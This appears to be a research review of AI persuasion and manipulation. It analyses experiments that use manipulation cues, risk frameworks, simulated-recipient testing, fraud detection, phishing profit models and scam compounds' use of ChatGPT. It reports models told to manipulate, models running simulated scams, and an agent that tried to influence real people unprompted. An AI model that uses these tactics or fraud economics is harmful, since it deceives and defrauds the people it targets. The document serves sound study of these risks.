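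- six flip cards that favoured one side
- a chat of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to deceive them or invent information
- a similar chat in which the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics

Participants then gave their opinion again. Those who started neutral or on the favoured side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway to the favoured end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 could therefore count as a success even though a much larger move, from 10 to 45, could not.

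Participants in each experiment then received two offers. The first was free and invited them to sign an anonymous petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The second invited them to donate some of their bonus money to a campaign group, stake it on their investment strategy, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed these choices were real, but the researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told them so at the end.

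These are not quite measures of compliance, because the model only argued for a policy, a fund or a supplement, and the study itself then made the offers. The petition always matched the opinion a participant ended up with, so nobody could sign out of guilt while still disagreeing. The finance measure seems to count anyone who staked the bonus, whichever fund they preferred. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people act on a changed opinion than about whether a model can get unconvinced people to comply.

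### Efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Chat without instructions to manipulate | Chat with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: opinion flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
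| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

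In policy and finance, both kinds of chat changed opinions more than the cards did, but they affected actions less than opinions. Only petition signing and staking the bonus showed statistically significant increases. The larger increase was about 10 percentage points, compared with 32 for the largest change in preference.

The cards were also one-sided, so these differences measure the effect of a chat beyond that of a one-sided card. The effect compared with no message could well be larger.

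Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but that ranking depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. The finance cards, written as analysts' views, strengthened only 17% of preferences, while the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, strengthened 58%. After a manipulative chat, a larger share of preferences was strengthened in health (59%) than in finance (49%). They acknowledge that the stronger health cards may explain part of the difference. The model may also have been worse at the health task, since participants found it less helpful and more repetitive there. The researchers suggest that its safety training on medical subjects could be the reason.

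### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12 comparisons in the published table of tests, although the paper's text gives a different count. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, even though their opinions strengthened less often.

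Akbulut and colleagues infer that results from one country may not apply in another. That is a sensible precaution, but these tests are weak evidence for it because they pool all the participants in each country, including those who only read cards. They therefore measure how readily people there change their minds, sign or pay after any one-sided information. To show that the model's influence varies, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the chat and card groups across countries. The policies, funds and sums of money also differed between India and the other two countries.

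### Propensity, and whether the tactics worked

The researchers counted eight tactics, or "cues", in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, meaning blaming or disparaging an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the participant
- raising doubts about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
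- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The model was still trying to win an argument in the second case, so the 8.8% does not describe ordinary use. In separate simulated conversations, where cue rates were generally higher, the rate was 1.9% when the model was told only to help someone decide.

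One kind of chat had more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but the outcomes differed little. The difference was 1.6 points for petition signing (95% interval about −2.4 to 5.5, calculated from the counts) and 3.7 points for flipped opinions (−2.4 to 9.7). The extra manipulation therefore had no large benefit for persuasion about policy, although a modest one is possible.

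In health, by contrast, instructions to manipulate raised the share of flipped preferences by 14 points compared with the chat without them, far too much to attribute to chance. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so the tactics may not have been responsible. Participants also rated the model as more knowledgeable and more helpful when it had those instructions, and that may have changed their minds instead. The finding that propensity doesn't predict efficacy rests mainly on the policy experiments.

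The model's most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and othering. Of these, only othering was associated with more change in opinion. Conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change the participant's opinion or behaviour in the intended direction. Casting doubt on other people and institutions was less common, but it was also associated with more change in opinion.

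These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of relationships they tested. They also revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The causation could also be reversed. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, and guilt would then correlate with failure even if it helped a little. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning individual cues, for example by comparing a model instructed to use only appeals to fear with one that had the same facts but made no such appeals.

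### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Labelling every reply by hand would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers used a language model as the judge. They gave it definitions and a few examples, then compared its labels with people's. On clear cases labelled by two to five university experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of the cues it reported were real.

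On hard cases, the judge's accuracy was only 57.3%, and people agreed with about 70% of the cues it reported. These cases were hard by design: they came from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and included no obviously innocent ones. Accuracy in ordinary conversations is probably between the two figures.

People did not provide a much firmer standard. When experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

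alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge model, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more stable than lay labellers. The low values are at least as strong a sign that people disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases.

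The definitions make some disagreement unavoidable. For instance, an appeal to fear counts as manipulation only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a judge has to know how large the danger is. In the courtroom games described earlier, reviewers agreed with a judge model 95% of the time, probably in part because the model could check claims against a list of evidence, which someone labelling an argument about facial recognition doesn't have.

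The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages. The judge flagged only 1.9% of the replies from a model that was just helping, so it did not often mislabel plain text as manipulation. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is therefore probably real.

Propensity can also mean a model's willingness to attempt harmful persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never attempted it, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A model can score badly on this test without using any manipulative cues, because a calm, well-argued case for joining a terrorist group still counts as an attempt.

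### What developers' risk frameworks cover

Several AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe how they will respond if a model acquires them. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. A company representative told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Under the current version, published in April (Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), a model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm is a reasonably likely result.

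Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Before releasing a model that has reached it, the company must judge from a written safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google recommends the same security level for protecting such a model's weights from theft as for models that could assist chemical or cyber attacks, and a lower one than for models that could speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. The manipulation level was still in use in October 2026, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devoted about 14 pages to it, including a section on outside testing.

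OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April of that year. The original framework had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and OpenAI graded each from low to critical. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its page on the change still gave that position in June 2026.

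According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger thezvi could find only the last criterion to explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The company has since revised the policy, so its commitments may have changed. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory lists persuasion and manipulation as one of seven frontier risks in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

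A company's framework is a poor guide to how its models behave. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, the model that agreed to nearly every harmful request came from Google, which has a threshold for manipulation, and the models that refused came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not breach Google's framework, which requires safeguards only once a model reaches the critical level. Someone choosing a model that resists misuse would learn more from refusal rates than from the company's framework.

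### Is a capability threshold worth having?

The best argument for a threshold is that it makes a company test for the danger before release and commits it in advance to a response. thezvi argues that the purpose of a framework is to track risks long before they become serious, and that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo by the time its effects were obvious. He accepts that a threshold is less necessary for harms that people can repair afterwards. The need for one therefore depends largely on whether the effects of manipulation can be reversed, as a bank payment sometimes can be but an election can't.

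Measurement is the main difficulty. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, partly because persuasion includes many skills, from winning a debate to building a relationship. Even in short chats, DeepMind's results varied by domain. Compared with the cards, the same model with the same kind of hidden goal strengthened many more preferences in finance but fewer in health. A threshold based on either result alone would be misleading for the other domain.

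Efficacy is also valuable in honest work. A model that explains vaccines clearly may change more minds than one that frightens people, so a limit on efficacy alone would restrict models that teach well as well as those that manipulate. Adding a limit on manipulative cues would help to separate them, but only if evaluators can agree on borderline cases.

Testing only the released model can also miss how customers improve it. Choosing the best of several drafts brought a small open model close to a leading commercial one. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's new framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Google says it tries to account for such improvements in its evaluations. But it also allows itself to consider whether rival models are equally capable and less protected, in which case releasing its own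 would add little risk. If every developer reasoned this way, a capability could become common without any of them having to hold back a model.

A threshold seems useful as a reason to run the tests, but much less useful for deciding when to withhold a model. Google's framework doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs or behaviour counts as "substantial", or what control group to measure it against. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether a model has reached the threshold.

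## Testing without human subjects

Google DeepMind's manipulation study needed more than 10,000 participants to test one model. Few developers can repeat that for every new version, and nobody can ethically let people lose money to a test fraud. Researchers therefore often use a second model as the recipient, ask a model to rate how persuasive a text is, or look for signs of fraud in the text itself. These methods are fast and cheap, but they are useful only if their results match those from human subjects.

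### A sender and a receiver

The simplest simulation is a game between two models. The sender argues for a claim, and the receiver states its position before and after reading the argument. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, ran such a game on 475 items from online debates and earlier persuasion research. The receiver chose a position from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour), and the sender's score was the number of points the receiver moved.

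The sender wrote a single message in one version of the game and had three rounds in another. The table gives average gains for some of the pairings.

| Sender | Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
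| Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |

With a single message, the choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. Seven senders facing the same Llama receiver gained between 0.01 and 0.23 points, while DeepSeek-R1 gained between 0.23 and 1.48 depending on the receiver. The smallest sender gained about five times as much from Mistral as DeepSeek-R1 did from Llama. Persuasion scores from a game like this can therefore be compared only between senders that faced the same receiver. The ranking of receivers also changed with the number of rounds, since Llama moved least after one message but Qwen moved least after three rounds.

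Cheng and You checked their receiver by having 45 people review 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 arguing with Llama. The participants generally found that Llama's changes of position were reasonable in direction and size. This doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the participants themselves, and nobody reviewed the transcripts with Mistral, a much more agreeable receiver.

### Adding human biases

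People often depart from the rules of probability when they update their beliefs, and a simulated recipient that follows those rules will miss this. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to build in the departures, using trials from the same Old Bailey archive as the courtroom games described earlier. They gave models equations from psychology and economics to follow. One of these, from the economist David Grether, can be written in terms of odds:

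new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. A rational juror has α = 1 and β = 1. Suppose such a juror starts out 20% sure of guilt, which is odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence of strength 4. The new odds are even, so the juror's belief in guilt rises to 50%. A juror who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) reaches 33%. One who gives too little weight to the starting odds (α = 0.5) reaches 67%, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect.

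Only large models could follow such equations from instructions alone, but reinforcement learning reduced the small models' error by 26.5% on settings of the equations not used in training. Small persuaders trained against a variety of these jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against rational jurors.

The 26.5% measures how closely a model follows an equation, so it doesn't show how closely the model resembles a person. Simulating the readers of a charity appeal would still require human data to choose α and β. The persuaders' gains were also measured on other models, including GPT-5-mini.

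### Comparing simulated people with real ones

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to state their belief after every message from GPT-5, instead of only at the beginning and end. Of the 84 people in one analysis, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early in the conversation, then moved partway back to their original position.

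A model with ordinary instructions to play the recipient did not reproduce these patterns well. GPT-5.4 rated how human the recipients seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80, and simulated recipients with ordinary instructions averaged about 65. A more elaborate simulation averaged 81. It kept a separate record of several linked beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention span and whether social media make people stupid, and updated them after each message.

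GPT-5.4 gave these ratings, so they don't show that people would also find the elaborate version humanlike. More importantly, the choice of simulation changed which of several leading models looked most persuasive. The ordinary simulated recipients also moved about 8 points towards a naive persuader, while the elaborate ones moved about 7 points away from it.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which simulated users were too cooperative and simulated customers varied less between groups than real ones. But it also cites a study that found similar trends among participants and their simulated "twins". Excessive cooperation is a particular problem for measuring compliance. Researchers can detect it by sending a plain request to a simulated control group, because a recipient that agrees to everything will agree to that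 too.

The largest comparison with measured changes in people's views uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like the alpha in the DeepMind study, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

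Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% and these values mean the models were right about 54% and 59% of the time.

The models also differed in how persuasive they rated the replies overall. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. A success rate estimated with one of these models could have been wrong by 17 to 30 percentage points in either direction.

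Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, since a poster's reaction depends on things that aren't in the text. A human stranger might not predict it much better. But some of it was systematic. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A sender who chose drafts by testing them on simulated readers might therefore reject emotional appeals that would have worked on real people.

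Using several models doesn't solve this if they share the same biases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) likewise argues that agreement between simulated software users can rule out a quirk of one model, but that claims about people still need to be checked with people. It also found that instructions that made some behaviour more human could make other behaviour less so.

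### Simulated fraud

In the delivery-fee experiment described earlier, Squire used four kinds of simulated buyer, from a credulous one to a guarded one who wanted to know who the seller was. The three less guarded kinds paid in 76% to 78% of conversations, and the guarded kind in 17%. The overall rate of 61% depends on Squire's decision to use the four kinds in equal numbers. A different mixture could have produced any rate between 17% and 78%.

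The buyers sometimes made mistakes a person would be very unlikely to make. In some conversations, the seller model abandoned its role and warned the buyer about the scam. Several buyers mistook such warnings for prompt injections, which are text planted to hijack a model's instructions, and at least one ignored the warning and paid.

The experiment is much better evidence about the sellers, because a fraudster could use the same models that played them. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in seven, agreed to payment on delivery in 88 and took money in advance in 25. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 never refused and took money in 90. Counting only refusals would make Opus and GPT look almost equally unsafe, although buyers lost money to GPT more than three times as often.

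The outcome labels are also reliable. A human coder who hadn't seen the automatic labels agreed with them in 92 of 100 conversations, and a second coder agreed with the first on all 30 that they both labelled. People can usually tell from a transcript whether a buyer paid, but judging whether an argument would change somebody's mind is much harder.

In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) simulated romance scams to estimate their cost. Medium-sized open models ran the scams without refusing and cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough to run the scams alone, and the safety features of leading models worked. But most of Squire's models, including several leading ones, ran the delivery scam. A model's refusal to take part in one kind of fraud is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse another, especially when the other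 looks like an ordinary sale.

### Models as judges

A model can also rate a text as an observer instead of playing the recipient. When Chen, Chen and Li asked their eight models to predict the poster's reaction as observers, all of them became harder to persuade, so one change in the instructions was enough to change the estimated success rate.

Model judges do better when they are tested against human opinion about which text is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human raters on 72% of comparisons, while two individual raters agreed with each other on only 56%. Those figures exaggerate the model's advantage, because a majority's opinion is less variable than one person's. On average, about 65% of raters sided with the majority, so the model matched the majority about seven percentage points more often than a typical rater did.

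Experts may not agree with each other much more than other people do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and chose the same one in only 100. But both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as did the judge models. Unreliable judgements of single texts can still identify the better writer over many texts if the errors are mostly random.

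Matching people's ratings is also easier than predicting their behaviour, which doesn't always follow the ratings. Models may not even match the ratings. Cheng and You cite a 2024 study by Esin Durmus and colleagues in which model scores correlated poorly with human judgements of persuasiveness.

The best results come from judges trained on measured human reactions, such as the scoring models used to pick replies in the *Science* experiments and to provide the reward for training Meta's advertising model. Both needed a lot of human data, and each predicted only the outcome it was trained on. A judge without such training is more useful for discarding weak drafts before a human trial than for replacing the trial.

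### Recognising fraud from the text

Detection requires a model to judge a text's purpose, not its effectiveness. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and it flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones.

The 97% depends heavily on which emails were in the test. Language models wrote 301 of the phishing emails, human experts wrote nine, and the other 53 were ordinary phishing emails from online databases. The published percentages imply that all ten misses were among the ordinary emails, of which Claude caught only 81%. Most of the model-written emails came from the same tool and template, so they may have shared features that made them easy to recognise.

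Claude could also see the sender's address and often gave it as a reason for suspicion, so the result doesn't show that a model can recognise phishing from the wording alone. Heiding and colleagues say that only the sender's intentions distinguish a high-quality phishing email from a legitimate one.

Gressel and colleagues had much less success detecting romance-baiting scams. They tested three common filters on 250 synthetic dialogues, each covering a week of conversation, and experts checked a sample for realism. None of the filters correctly identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classed a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

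Two of the filters, from OpenAI and Google, mainly detect abusive language, so they were unlikely to catch fraud and also missed every fake tax demand in the study. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, but none of its few flags on the romance-baiting dialogues was correct. Those dialogues covered only the first contact and the building of trust, before anyone asks for money. Each message was friendly and looked harmless on its own, even though the conversation was leading up to a fraud.

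Gressel and colleagues propose that detectors should analyse how a whole conversation develops, for example by checking whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments. That seems more promising than checking single messages, but a detector has more chances to be wrong in a long conversation. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 24% of harmless conversations that are 280 messages long.

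### When fraud is rare

False alarms matter even more when nearly all messages are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 emails are fraudulent and that a detector catches 97% of them. The share of flagged emails that are really fraudulent is:

share = r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the proportion of emails that are fraudulent, t is the proportion of fraudulent emails the detector catches, and f is the proportion of honest emails it flags.

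| False-alarm rate | Fraudulent emails flagged | Honest emails flagged | Flagged emails that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 97 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 97 | about 10 | 91% |

A detector that correctly clears 99% of honest emails would still flag ten of them for every fraud it caught. Catching all 100 frauds instead of 97 would hardly help, because the flagged honest emails would still outnumber the frauds by about ten to one. Someone who assumes a flagged email is 97% likely to be fraudulent makes the same mistake as the juror who neglects the starting odds.

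The phishing test couldn't reveal this problem because 95% of its emails were phishing. Its 18 legitimate emails were also far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. With no false alarms among 18, the 95% confidence interval still runs from zero to about 18%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would have required nearly 4,000 legitimate emails with no false alarms.

The same detector is much more useful where fraud is common. If one in ten of the emails that employees report as suspicious is fraudulent, about 92% of the emails flagged by a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be fraudulent. For an ordinary inbox, a warning to check with the sender through another channel is safer than automatic deletion, because a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary phone call rather than the loss of a genuine email.

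## From test results to harm in the world

A compliance rate measures only one step between sending a message and harming someone. The message first has to reach people who will pay attention to it, and the harm then depends on how much each victim loses. Mediocre messages that reach millions can therefore cause more harm than a model that does very well in an experiment but that hardly anyone talks to.

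### Multiplying the chain

For a fraud, the expected harm is roughly the product of four numbers:

harm = people reached × share who engage × share of those who comply × loss per victim

Most of the experiments in earlier sections measured only the third number. In many of them, participants were paid to read or chat, so nearly everyone engaged, and the requests were harmless, so nobody lost anything.

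Suppose a fraudster writes to 100,000 people, 2% reply, 5% of those eventually pay, and each victim loses $1,000. (These numbers are invented.) For the same extra money, the fraudster can either use a model that doubles compliance or reach ten times as many people.

| | People reached | People who engage | Share of those who comply | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | $100,000 |
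| Compliance doubles | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $200,000 |
| Reach rises tenfold | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reach rises tenfold, but only 0.4% engage | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $200,000 |

The tenfold rise in reach does five times as much harm as the doubling of compliance. But if a fraudster has already written to the people most likely to reply, the rest will reply at a lower rate. If overall engagement falls to a fifth of its old level, the two options do equal harm (last row).

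Reach also has more room to grow than the compliance rate. The model's 46% rate in the week-long chats could rise to at most 100%, slightly more than double, while a list of addresses can grow a hundredfold.

The four numbers aren't independent. A more tempting offer may get more replies from people who later become suspicious and drop out, which is the problem Herley described. Doubling the clicks in a phishing test therefore may not double the number of victims.

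The average loss per victim varies widely between types of fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Among complaints that mentioned AI, the average loss was about $145,000 for investment fraud and $12,800 for phishing (both calculated from the published totals). One more victim of investment fraud therefore adds about as much loss as 11 more victims of phishing. Researchers often test phishing because clicks are easy to measure, but phishing accounted for about 1% of the losses in these complaints, compared with 71% for investment fraud.

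### How much automation saves a phisher

Heiding and colleagues carried their phishing results through a similar chain to estimate a phisher's profit. They concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences. The calculation for each email is:

profit = click rate × share of clicks that pay × payoff − wage × time − other costs

The researchers took the click rates from their own experiment and the payoff of $136 per successful fraud from industry estimates. They had no reliable figures for how many people pay after clicking, so they used the rates at which visitors to legitimate businesses' websites become customers. These were 0.6% in the lowest industry, 2.35% at the median and 7.9% in the highest. They valued the phisher's time at the average Russian wage, $5.47 an hour.

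| | Human experts | Automated model |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54% | 54% |
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per email | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Hourly profit if 0.6% of clicks pay | a loss of $4.60 | $17.90 |
| Hourly profit if 2.35% of clicks pay | a loss of $2.00 | $94.80 |
| Hourly profit if 7.9% of clicks pay | $6.10 | $338.60 |

The fifty-fold figure appears to come from the last row, the only case considered in which human experts make a profit. The two click rates are practically the same, so better persuasion doesn't explain the difference. Automation less than doubles the profit per email. The rest of the advantage comes from volume, since one person can send 60 automated emails in an hour but only two written by hand.

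The comparison probably overstates how much time the experts need. In the experiment they wrote one email for all 24 people in their group, but the cost model assumes 30 minutes of work per recipient. Spreading those 30 minutes over 24 people raises the experts' hourly profit in the last row to about $274, only a fifth below the automated model's. Heiding and colleagues reasonably argue that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, so the advantage of automation depends on how many people one human-written email can serve.

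The result is just as sensitive to the click rate, which came from 26 volunteers. In the test on older people in California, only 4.5% of the chatbots' emails led to a click. The profit on an automated email falls from about $1.58 to less than a cent at that rate and the median share of clicks that lead to a payment.

Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also warn that the largest profits may last only until people and companies adapt. However, the $136 payoff is far below the average loss reported in phishing complaints to the FBI, although people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain.

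Automation also has a start-up cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. To recover this, a phisher would have to write to about 2,900 people if 7.9% of clicks brought in money, 10,200 at the median rate and 54,100 at the lowest. Buying a tool instead of building one could lower these numbers a great deal. The Senate Aging Committee's *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026) puts the price of scam software on criminal markets at as little as $20, though it gives no evidence that such software works as well as the researchers' tool.

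Savings are much smaller when a sender has to pay to reach people, because a model makes the text almost free but doesn't lower the price of advertising space or give voters more time. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. These figures include the cost of reaching people and imply a saving of 25% to 52%.

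### The missing effects in politics

If models can out-persuade experts, their influence should be visible outside experiments by now. Tadepalli looked for this influence in politics and on social media in November 2026 and found almost none.

Campaigns in that month's US midterm elections had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. Tadepalli reasons that if AI persuasion were effective, the side using it would have gained from a late swing that polls partly missed. Instead, the Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

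This is weak evidence about the models in the experiments. Viewers can't argue with an AI-generated advertisement or ask it questions. An election result also has many causes, so the side that spent more on AI could have gained from it and still lost.

Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters provide a closer comparison. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli considers this far from powerful. But an hour is about four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments with debaters, so more than 10% to 20% of those who replied may have talked long enough to be influenced. Tadepalli gives no reply rate for human volunteers sending similar texts, so we can't tell whether the chatbots did unusually badly.

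With so few replies, even very strong persuasion would be invisible in the result. In the second petition experiment, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. If the voters who replied to the campaign had been just as easy to influence, the effect across everyone it contacted would have been:

0.017 × 19.7 ≈ 0.33 percentage points

That is one extra act for every 300 people contacted. Polls that were wrong by four points couldn't reveal an effect of that size, especially since the effects of such conversations on opinion fade over the following months. The lack of a swing is good evidence that AI persuasion did not have a large total effect on the election, but it can't show whether the models were unpersuasive or reached too few people.

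Tadepalli favours the second explanation, at least in part, because a campaign has to win people's attention first and a study doesn't. Simon also considers winning people's attention harder than persuading them. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for persuasion studies may not hold their views very strongly, in which case the studies would overstate how persuasive the models are even to people who are willing to listen.

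Foreign influence operations seem to have had the same difficulty finding an audience. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one may be harder to catch. The first report also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

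Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Linch's definition of persuasion also covers getting attention and influencing large groups, so this rating is compatible with the models' lead over champion debaters. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression that AI has had limited effects in the world than to the experiments. This is a reasonable way to judge the whole process from test results to harm, but a poor way to judge any single step in it.

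Linch describes a case in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, with comments written by GPT-4o. The accounts appear to have been more persuasive than 98% of the forum's real users. The people they argued with had not signed up for an experiment, so the models' ability to persuade does not seem to be limited to the laboratory. But ChangeMyView users come looking for arguments, so the accounts didn't have to compete for attention as a campaign would. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, so we don't know how well honest accounts would have done.

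Such attempts may not come only from people who launch a campaign. According to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent under test had tried to influence real people without being instructed to.

### Language models in scam compounds

Tadepalli's argument covers politics and social media but not private fraud, which can succeed by persuading a much smaller share of the people it reaches. One extra act per 300 people would rarely decide an election, but a fraud that gained one extra $1,000 payment per 300 people would bring in over $3 million more for every million people contacted.

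There is direct evidence that fraudsters use language models. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or with romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 had done the basic work of messaging people, and most of these workers were victims of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

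The researchers added questions about AI in late 2024, so only 34 of the interviews cover it. All 34 interviewees reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to improve the tone of their messages, translate them and draft replies based on the conversation so far. Fewer described trials in which the model wrote opening messages or helped one worker handle several conversations at once.

Most of these uses affect reach as well as persuasion. A worker who could write only in Chinese can now hold a fluent conversation in Portuguese, which exposes people whom the language barrier used to protect. A worker who can handle more conversations at once also reaches more people with the same labour.

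Much of the work seems suitable for automation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, mainly by following scripts. Workers asked early about a person's job and circumstances, and dropped anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply. After winning someone's trust, they handed the conversation to senior staff, who persuaded the person to invest. Interviewees thought this last stage was too important to leave to software.

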